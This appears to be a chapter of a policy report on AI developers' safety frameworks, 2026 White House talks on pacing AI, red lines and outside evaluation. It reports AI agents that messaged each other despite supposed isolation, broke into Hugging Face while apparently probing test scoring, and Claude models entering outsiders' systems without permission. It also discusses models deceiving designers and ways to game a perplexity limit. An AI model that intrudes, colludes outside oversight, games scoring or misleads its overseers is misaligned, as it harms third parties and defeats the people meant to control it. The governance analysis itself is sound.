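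| Version | Added or tightened | Removed, loosened or tied to rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Threshold for speeding up AI research | Self-replication only prompts more tests; testing rules relaxed |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Threshold for help to state weapons programmes; AI research threshold split in two | Promise to define each level's tests in advance |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | None | Protection against sophisticated insiders at the third level |
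| Anthropic, February 2026 | Regular risk reports, public safety goals, external review in some cases | Cyber category; strictest safeguards now depend on rivals |
| Anthropic, April to July 2026 | Trust can demand external review and must approve reviewers | AI research threshold narrowed twice; fewer staff see unredacted reports |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Threshold for AI self-improvement | Low and Medium levels; persuasion; safeguards may fall if a rival's do |
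| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Measures against models that deceive their overseers | Separate autonomy threshold; adoption may depend on rivals |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Threshold for harmful manipulation | No category removed |

By early 2026, each of the three companies had a framework that allowed for weaker safeguards if competitors were careless. Each clause is defensible alone, but together they mean that one reckless developer could give the other three a reason to relax their safeguards. A company also can't tell what its own framework requires without knowing what its rivals are doing.

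### A threshold that kept changing

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends partly on how the company defines "dramatic" acceleration. It considers the threshold crossed if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automation. "Dramatically" means double the normal rate, so that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. If developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods each year, the combined gain is ninefold in one year and 81-fold in two. The threshold would then require a gain of roughly 81-fold in a single year.

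The February 2026 wording could be read as meaning a doubling of researchers' productivity. Anthropic ruled out that reading in April. It would have been easier to satisfy, since researchers who work twice as fast do not necessarily double the rate of progress. In July, Anthropic also ruled out measuring the doubling against what progress would have been without advanced AI tools. For example, if progress would have slowed from a gain of 9 a year to 3 without the tools, but the tools keep it at 9, they have more than doubled the pace. The threshold is still not crossed, because overall progress is no faster than before. Anthropic explained that it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady overall pace might well just continue.

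Four months later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold anyway. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which the company based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, Anthropic had concluded in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, with some uncertainty, that the model itself did not meet the threshold.

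Both statements can be true, but they leave the consequences unclear. The policy requires external review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold. If Anthropic counts as having crossed it only because of models it expects to build, the wording does not clearly require a review yet. The company has allowed some outside review anyway, including by the evaluation organisation METR.

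### Do thresholds move when models approach them?

Critics can point to the timing of these changes. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the month it first had to apply it, and redefined its AI research threshold twice in the months before declaring that threshold met. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, eleven days after its warning about Astra. The company explained that most of the document dated from 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). One of its unreleased models had also broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which exposed a weakness, since OpenAI had not been monitoring that model.

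Because of the gap in the 2025 version, OpenAI had to decide what Critical required while it had a model that might already have reached that level. It made a new monitoring system compulsory for its most capable training runs. The system checks every token, the small units of text that a model processes, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It adds about 20% to the computing needed. OpenAI also paused training for about two weeks. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical and set out safeguards for release. These measures were substantial, but OpenAI chose them after learning what the model could do, and a threshold is supposed to settle such measures beforehand.

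OpenAI's capacity to apply the framework was in dispute at the same time. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Other cases count against the critics. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) notes that when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had a model that might have reached its biological threshold in 2025, each applied the corresponding safeguards as a precaution. None of them could prove that its model was dangerous, and any of them could have used that as a reason to withhold the safeguards. OpenAI could also have found that Astra fell short of the Critical threshold, and Anthropic could have waited for better evidence before declaring its AI research threshold met.

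The dates alone prove little either way. Anthropic revised its policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026, including five times in 2026, and developers now release models so often that almost any revision comes shortly before a release. A better test would apply the old wording to the models a company had at the time of each change. If a model would have crossed the old threshold but not the new one, the critics' reading becomes much stronger. Outsiders can rarely run this test because it requires internal results, and even with those results, the old thresholds were often too vague to give a clear answer.

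Comparing texts also can't show how a company will behave, and some developers have been more cautious than their frameworks required. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview two months after dropping its cyber category. On 30 November it postponed its next model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it could wait longer "if we are not satisfied" by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). When Anthropic updated its website on 2 December, the policy in force still had no threshold for cyberattacks.

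The delay also bears on the claim that a company gains nothing by pausing alone. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, although the company was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates. Six weeks is a short pause, and investors may have had other reasons to buy, but they did not react as if pausing alone were too commercially damaging for a company to promise.

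## A case report: the 2026 talks on pacing AI development

In September 2026 the heads of four rival AI companies said that their industry should slow down. Seventeen days later, six companies signed an accord at the White House that did not limit the pace of development. Some developers had asked for stricter rules than the government would support, whereas in most bargaining models the regulator wants strict rules and developers want loose ones.

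### The summer before the talks

In June, Anthropic proposed mandatory testing of advanced models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was moving far faster than the political institutions meant to deal with it.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, during a test of their hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, although OpenAI believed it had isolated them from one another. About 700 joined the attack, and they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. The break-in did little economic damage. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Anthropic also reported four cases in which Claude models had entered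 outsiders' systems without permission, and that Meta disclosed a testing incident of its own.

The break-in gave outsiders evidence that did not depend on a developer's account of its models. OpenAI could hardly have hidden an attack on another company the way it could have hidden a bad test result.

By September the pressure came from both AI company staff and Congress. Employees of the leading companies had published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and an Anthropic researcher had resigned, warning about the threat to humanity. With midterm elections less than two months away, members of Congress were asking the Speaker to keep the House in session to act on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced systems.

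### What Amodei proposed on 12 September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that this development could outpace developers' ability to control it. The second was that, within six to twelve months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

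He had seen little point in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Now, he argued, an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of continuous access that employees have. They would get offices, badges and company laptops, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once and asked governments to require it of other companies.
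2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would need government support, because competition law restricts what rivals can agree among themselves.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. Amodei thought a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses the most achievable, testing before release harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still.

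The third step limits how much the second can achieve. Amodei accepted that if American companies slowed by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would overtake them. If that lead is shorter than the year or two he hoped for, the democracies can't gain that time by themselves.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports when the responses came. Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed at 12.30, and in the evening Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. None of the three named a rate of progress he would accept. Altman said that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators, and that it need not wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules before acting on safety.

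### The accord of 29 September

Sources give the accord two names. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* call it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in the Center for AI Safety newsletter *AISN #83*, call it "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The second name is better supported, because the archive of presidential documents at the University of California, Santa Barbara, files the text under it and Amodei, who signed the accord, also uses it. The first name may be a heading within the document. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general. President Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the term the same day.

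Trump signed with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of checks: internal controls, an internal team to see that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Set against Amodei's essay, the two pages contain much less:

| Subject | Amodei's essay | The accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who looks in from outside | Evaluators embedded in the company, with access like an employee's | An independent auditor or evaluator that the company chooses |
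| What they examine | Safety practices, incidents, and the alignment of models and training processes | Whether the company's controls and monitoring work as intended |
| Common standards | Companies agree on them, with government help where the law requires it | Companies meet regularly to establish them |
| Speed of development | Limits on the rate of progress | No limit |
| Legislation | Governments require embedded evaluators | Laws may make sense eventually |

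Companies must monitor their models' abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, but no level of ability requires them to act. An auditor could confirm that a company's controls work perfectly while the company releases a model most people would consider too dangerous. The closest thing to a fixed limit is the promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Several of the signatories' models had recently done so.

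The Seoul commitments of 2024 required thresholds, which the accord does not, but were weaker on outside review.

The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Duball reports that he also told reporters it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. This is an argument for letting developers check themselves on the grounds that they know more about their models than outsiders do. It fits badly with the accord's third layer, which depends on an outside auditor being able to check the models.

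On the same day, Republican Senator Ted Cruz blocked a bill by Democratic Senator Mark Warner for access to models before release. Trump opposed legislation, and Speaker Mike Johnson said an earlier House task force's proposals had become obsolete and consensus was hard to reach. Companies in the talks so had little reason to fear that Congress would soon impose something stricter. The accord's terms were light, as the earlier bargaining example predicts when a law is unlikely.

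The White House separately took up a small part of Amodei's third step, a new hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

### The dispute over the yardstick

In that November sequel, Amodei called for legislation on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing more generally. He also reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He still thought stopping development was neither feasible nor desirable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found it frustrating that Amodei asserts more than he argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

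OpenAI made a different proposal on 30 November. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and revise them over time. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they proposed measuring progress by perplexity.

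Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options, so lower is better.

The measure appeals to negotiators because it yields one number, which anyone who can see the model's probabilities can calculate on a text of their choice. It also captures improvements in training methods, which a compute threshold does not capture. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, had led research in 2020 showing that a closely related measure improves predictably as developers add data and computation.

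Kaplan nonetheless rejected perplexity as a basis for limits. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), he gave the company's own perplexity figures and offered to work on the problem together. He objected that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable, and that companies could easily game it. He also argued that it would push them toward reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. That training can make a model much better at finding security flaws without making it any better at predicting ordinary text.

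A limit would reverse companies' usual incentive to look good on a test. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 8. Its developer could halve all the probabilities it reports and spread the other half evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The perplexity would rise to nearly 16, but the model would still rank every possible next token in the same order and be just as useful. An evaluator with full access could detect and undo this trick. A subtler trick, such as training the model to predict certain kinds of text badly, would be harder to catch.

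The choice of measure also affects who has to slow down first:

- **Perplexity** restrains a company whose advantage comes from very large initial training runs. A rival that relies on reinforcement learning, or on large teams of agents, could keep improving under the same limit.
- **Training compute** restrains whoever spends the most, and favours a company that gets more from each operation.
- **Tests of dangerous abilities** come closest to the harm itself, but they favour companies with enough influence to decide which tests count.

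Kaplan published Anthropic's figures, which makes it less likely that he was merely protecting a bad score. But negotiators would need the other companies' figures on the same texts to know which company a perplexity limit would stop first.

A limit on the level of ability and a limit on the rate of progress also favor different companies. Suppose the leading company stands at 100 on some agreed scale and a rival at 80. If both must stop at 120, the rival can catch up. If both may gain at most 10 points a quarter, the leader can still be 20 points ahead after a year. OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on the level, while Amodei's five principles include a limit on the rate. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Anthropic was in the lead.

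Each proposal therefore suits the company that made it, at least in this simple case. That doesn't show why either company chose its proposal, since both proposals also have a plausible safety argument. Sudden acceleration is the danger that most worries Amodei, and a speed limit addresses it directly. OpenAI's condition on passing a limit also makes it less clear who would benefit, because the advantage would go to whichever company could first show that its safeguards were adequate, which could well be the leader.

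### Why did developers ask to slow down?

The simplest explanation is that the companies were sincerely alarmed, and the best evidence is what they gave up. Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic admitted outside evaluators before anyone required it to, and on 30 November it delayed its next model by six weeks. Amodei also publicly changed his mind about whether slowing down made sense. But Altman may have had other reasons to put off a share sale. And according to a New York Times report that Duball summarises, OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the break-in, without effect. If the alarm was sincere, it led to a change of policy only after a public incident.

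Berkowitz offered a more strategic explanation, that putting safety first in public might be the industry's "only route to avoid a crackdown that's not on its terms". The timing fits, since the executives spoke 51 days before the midterms, when Congress was restless and at least one senator wanted a ban. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, an industry in that position offers just enough to keep its opponents from campaigning for a law.

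If the companies had made their offers only to pre-empt regulation, the offers should have shrunk after 29 September, when the president had shown that he would settle for self-regulation and the Warner bill had failed. Instead, they grew more specific. But the threat of regulation later rose again. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), and in early December members of Congress proposed stricter federal bills. A company that expected those bills would have had good reason to propose its own terms first. This motive explains Anthropic's October draft bill, which would have let the government block only imminent catastrophes, more easily than it explains Amodei's essays.

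David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Amodei's essay gives this suspicion some support. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is the same benefit firms in any industry get when they agree not to compete too hard. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and Karpf points out that a company in the lead has a particular interest in who sets the pace.

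Rivals' endorsements count against the idea that Anthropic was trying to lock in its own lead, since a slower race would make it harder for Musk's company to catch up. But they don't rule out capture by the leading companies as a group. A joint slowdown would save all of them money, and a newcomer that grew large enough to need resident evaluators would find it harder to pay for them than they would.

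Sacks's dare is a reasonable test in principle, but it is unclear what would count as passing. Anthropic has accepted evaluators and postponed a release, as a company serious about pacing would. But Amodei had said from the start that pacing did not mean halting training, so outsiders can't tell from a release date whether development has slowed.

### Did the White House hold the companies back?

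None of these motives explains why the companies agreed to so little in the accord. Alarmed companies would have wanted limits on speed, those seeking protection from competition would have wanted a binding rule, and even those trying to head off Congress might have offered more than an auditor they chose themselves.

The White House was able to keep the terms light and had reason to. Amodei's limits on progress depended partly on government support, so a refusal by the administration would have hurt the willing companies more than their refusal to sign would have hurt the administration. The White House did not want to lose ground to China, and it could present almost any jointly signed text as a success. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". On this reading, the government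 was the strongest party, and the text moved toward its position, which favored less regulation than some of the companies wanted.

The White House wanted all six companies to sign, which may also explain why the accord has no limit on speed. The companies had different interests. Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train models, so slower development could reduce its sales, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". If everyone had to agree, the least willing company could have set the terms, as in Manzini and Mariotti's model. Drafts of the accord or notes from the meeting could show whether anyone proposed a limit on speed and who removed it.

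The White House explanation is most convincing on speed, because companies had some reason to fear competition law if they acted without the government. It is less convincing on outside scrutiny, because nothing in the accord prevented the companies from jointly promising embedded evaluators, and Altman had already said that OpenAI could act without new laws. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a start", but its signatories set no date for a second step.

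This case also exposes a gap in the worked bargain, which treats developers as a single party that always prefers a lower threshold. In an AI race, a developer may prefer strict rules for everyone to no rules, but prefer no rules to strict rules that bind only itself. The models by Han and by Laufer and their colleagues allow for this, and they fit Amodei's behaviour better, because he made one promise unilaterally and made the more demanding ones conditional on what others did. When developers have such preferences, a government can weaken an agreement by declining to enforce it.

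### Civil society outside the meeting

No civil society group signed the accord, and campaigners worked outside it. Hiscott and Hendrycks reported in October on the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the AI race would reduce the risk. Karpf welcomed Amodei's admission that commercial incentives make the danger worse, but questioned whether the industry should police itself at all.

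Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology did find a way to impose costs directly, bringing a class action against OpenAI with the law firm Gerstein Harrow over the Hugging Face break-in. Duball reports that they argue the agents' autonomy is no defence. If the case succeeds, developers will have a stronger reason to contain their agents, whatever the accord requires. The case would affect the bargaining over thresholds mainly if companies offered to accept stricter rules in return for protection from such suits.

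Amodei named METR, a non-profit, as a possible embedded evaluator, a role that would let its staff see much more than a campaigner can. They could report that a company had broken its own safety commitments, but the company would still set those commitments and, under the accord, could choose a different evaluator.

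## Red lines: cases where developers did not write the first draft

In the talks on pacing, companies made the proposals and the White House decided how much to accept. Scientists, campaigners and legislators wrote the first versions of most red lines, so these cases can help separate the influence of drafting a text from the influence of having the power to refuse it.

### Five lines from Beijing

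The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together scientists from China and the West. At a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, 24 experts signed a joint statement, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. They included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that no AI system should:

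- be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial loss or similar harm
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines.

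The statement would require developers to show convincingly that their systems will not cross a red line. Countries whose rules fell short of a global standard would lose access to global markets. These terms go well beyond the commitments that companies signed in Seoul two months later.

On the second day, the scientists presented the lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Most of the industry therefore seems to have seen the text only after the scientists wrote it. But Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023 that covered weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, so developers may have influenced the choice of topics without attending.

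The scientists differed from those frameworks mainly on what should happen after a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI's framework allowed it to release GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections after the model reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The Beijing statement rules out the ability itself, which a model at that level almost certainly has, so no safeguard would have made the release acceptable under the statement.

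The group turned to enforcement in Venice that September, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Under its plan, reproduced in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, developers would have to convince their own country's authorities that a system will not cross the red lines. A meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 produced another call for red lines, which AI Safety in China's *World AI Conference Recap* records.

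### The Global Call and the United Nations

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two non-profits run, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Some employees of leading developers signed it as individuals, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta did not.

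The campaign offers ten examples of possible red lines without endorsing any of them, and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This makes its text easier to sign, because someone worried about autonomous weapons and someone worried about self-replicating software can both support it. But no one can tell from the signatures how much support either prohibition has.

The Call urges governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026 that is "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", but the steps it suggests for that date are much more modest: a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or a statement by willing countries launching them. In early December 2026 there was still no sign of an agreement.

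The organisers had hoped that the UN's new scientific panel would publish a brief on clear and verifiable red lines, and that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance would define a set in July. In June the panel warned that AI was outpacing both science and governments' ability to adapt, according to UNRIC, and the Dialogue held its first meeting on 6 and 7 July. The panel's warning supports the campaign's case for urgency but does not propose a prohibition. The General Assembly had asked the panel for reports that were "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which left it little room to propose bans.

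The organisers also held six workshops in five countries, and report that the same six concerns came up independently each time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. The same campaign convened all the workshops, so this is weaker evidence of a consensus than it sounds. Others use the term "red lines" for different concerns. *Job fears, security risks spark call for Chinese government 'red lines'* (Ji) reports that Chinese government advisers want the state to set red lines because of threats to jobs and data security.

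### Which lines recur, and who has adopted them

The Beijing statement and the Call's examples clearly share three items. The column on measurement gives only a rough judgement.

| Line | Beijing statement | Global Call's examples | Can outsiders measure it? | Closest adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Yes | Yes | Partly; tests measure knowledge better than practical help | Developers, as a threshold for safeguards |
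| Damaging cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Partly, with access to the model | OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as a threshold |
| Unapproved self-replication or self-improvement | Yes | Yes | Partly, with access to the model | Developers, as a threshold for some forms |
| Deceiving designers or regulators | Yes | No | Poorly | Google DeepMind, as safeguards |
| Power seeking | Yes | No | Poorly; "unduly" calls for judgement | EU Code of Practice, indirectly, under loss of control |
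| Systems that nobody can shut down | No | Yes | Partly, through drills | California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed |
| AI control of nuclear weapons | No | Yes | Only by the governments concerned | United States and China, in principle |
| Killing without meaningful human control | No | Yes | Poorly, in secret programmes | Anthropic, in contract terms |
| Mass surveillance and social scoring | No | Yes | Poorly, in secret programmes | UNESCO's 193 members, in a recommendation; the EU bans social scoring |
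| Mass manipulation | No | Yes | Partly | EU, for some harmful techniques |
| AI posing as a human | No | Yes | Yes, by using the product | EU, as a duty to disclose |
| Sexual images of children | No | Yes | Yes, by checking what a system produces | EU, in its July 2026 amendments |

Bengio, Hinton and Yao signed both texts, so the overlap is not independent confirmation. Governments have mostly banned particular uses of AI, while companies have adopted the prohibitions on dangerous abilities but turned them into thresholds that a model may cross if it has enough safeguards.

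Abilities are also harder to test. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, describe the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model can answer questions about biology without being able to help a novice build a weapon. When tests are inconclusive, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Biological tests of Anthropic's recent models showed neither that the risk was low nor that it was high, so under the Beijing statement those models could not have gone ahead.

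If a model consistently misleads its designers about its abilities, their tests will not show that it has crossed a red line.

Some proposals base their thresholds on training compute instead of tests of ability. Scholefield and colleagues found that drafts for international agreements, most of them from academics and campaigners, would regulate models above thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. The lowest is about 1/300 of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and 1/100,000 of the American threshold of 10²⁶. One proposal would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵, which would have outlawed leading models on sale in 2026. Drafts from outside the industry can be much stricter, but no government has adopted any of these.

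### How the EU's bans acquired exceptions

The AI Act's prohibitions are red lines that did become law, and they have applied since February 2025. Regulators can fine a company up to 7% of its worldwide turnover for breaking one, compared with 3% for breaches of the duties on general-purpose models.

Most of the dispute over the EU's red lines concerned the police. The Commission's 2021 proposal already had exceptions to its ban on live facial recognition in public places. Parliament voted to remove them in 2023, and the member states had them restored.

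| Use of AI | Commission's proposal, 2021 | Parliament's position, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition by police in public | Banned, with three exceptions | Banned outright | Banned, with three exceptions |
| Recognising emotions | Not banned | Banned in policing, border control, workplaces and education | Banned in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
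| Predicting who will commit a crime | Not banned | Banned | Banned if based solely on profiling or personality |
| Scraping facial images to build databases | Not banned | Banned | Banned |

Under the final text, police may use live facial recognition to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours. The Act excludes systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an intelligence service may be able to use live facial recognition where the police cannot.

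The Act is closer to the member states' position than Parliament's text was, but it contains several bans that were not in the Commission's proposal. The new bans on employers and schools largely survived, and the exceptions went mainly to the governments' own agencies. Developers were not the main opponents here, yet the result resembles the cases where they were. In both, a party that would be subject to a rule, and whose consent the drafters needed, won leeway for itself.

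### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026 Anthropic tried to hold the US government to red lines the company had set. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises a federal appeals court's account of the dispute. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until the 27th to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on the 26th.

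A department spokesman said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If so, Anthropic's limits would have had little practical effect on the department, and the two sides were mainly fighting over who decides how the model is used. The department argued that an operation might fail if a supplier could restrict its model. Anthropic replied that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

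According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Hegseth then labelled Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain, ordered all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military business. Anthropic says this cost it billions of dollars, far more than the $200 million contract in dispute.

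Hegseth had used two different laws for the designation, so the case went to two courts:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 March | A district judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocks the sanctions before her |
| 8 April | The federal appeals court in Washington declines to suspend the designation under the other law |
| 27 August | Lin strikes down the first designation, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors |
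| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the other designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Lin's reasoning relied on the department's outside option. She wrote in March that if it was worried about the chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her August finding that the government wanted "to make a public example" of the company for criticising it. In terms of the earlier bargaining model, the sanctions made a failed negotiation worse for Anthropic and for any supplier that might refuse next.

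The appeals court's majority applied a broader law. It held that a company can be a supply-chain risk, whatever its motives, if it might alter a product in a way that denies the military a function. On that reading, safety training that makes a model refuse a military task could count as such a risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that any replacement supplier would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same designation.

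Groups that often disagree took Anthropic's side. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) was also filed on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the libertarian Cato Institute, and TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) added support from business. On the other side, Thayer's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objected to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

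Neither side has won outright. According to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026), the remaining designation is in force and the case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because that court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

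Anthropic wrote the limits and has kept them, but it could not make its customer accept them. Four days after the September ruling, it signed the White House accord with the same administration. There is no evidence that the dispute affected what Anthropic asked for in the accord, although the company had more reason than the other signatories to avoid another quarrel.

### Should industry help to write red lines?

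One argument for keeping companies out of drafting red lines is that a red line marks something unacceptable whatever its benefits, so the cost to developers is irrelevant. Developers who help write it have an incentive to turn a ban into a threshold. They may also narrow the range of harms it covers. Raman and colleagues argue that company frameworks concentrate on dramatic misuse, such as biological weapons, and leave out slower harms, such as large-scale discrimination, which lets the industry escape responsibility for them.

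The researchers' own experience complicates the argument. Their first draft, in November 2024, covered only abilities that malicious users could exploit. They added broader harms to society after consultations with people from industry, academia, government and civil society. Industry's participation did not prevent a wider list, though the researchers kept control of the text and did not need anyone to sign it.

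The EU's bans bind companies whether or not they agree, because the EU can fine them and control access to its market. The objection that prohibitions have no effect unless a developer accepts them is therefore too strong. Testing is a more serious obstacle, since only developers have full access to their models. For example, someone has to turn "substantially" in the Beijing statement's line on weapons into a result that a laboratory can check.

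A possible compromise is to consult developers about the tests but not the limit. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong suggests that scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere work out what to test, what evidence to require and how to check a model without exposing its weights or trade secrets. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has begun to list ways people could misuse AI in its field, which could supply some of the content for the tests.

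But Dong also warns that verification cannot remove politics from decisions about where to set the lines, and the choice of test can change what counts as crossing a line even when its wording stays the same. If crossing the weapons line requires proof from a long laboratory trial with novices, few models will be shown to have crossed it before their successors are on sale. If a written biology exam is enough, most leading models may already have crossed it.

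## What outsiders have been able to find out about the models

A government can ban AI from helping with biological weapons and still not know which models do so, because developers hold most of the evidence. A regulator or civil society group that wants to negotiate a capability threshold needs at least five kinds of information. Outsiders have obtained some information of each kind, mostly from companies that agreed to share it.

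| Information | Why a negotiator needs it | Who outside the company has had it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | They show how close a model is to a threshold | The public, in summary; METR and the UK's AI Security Institute also run their own tests |
| Elicitation effort, or how hard testers tried to bring out a model's full ability | A half-hearted test makes a model look safer than it is | METR, which reviewed the methods of OpenAI's risk experiments on its gpt-oss models in 2025 |
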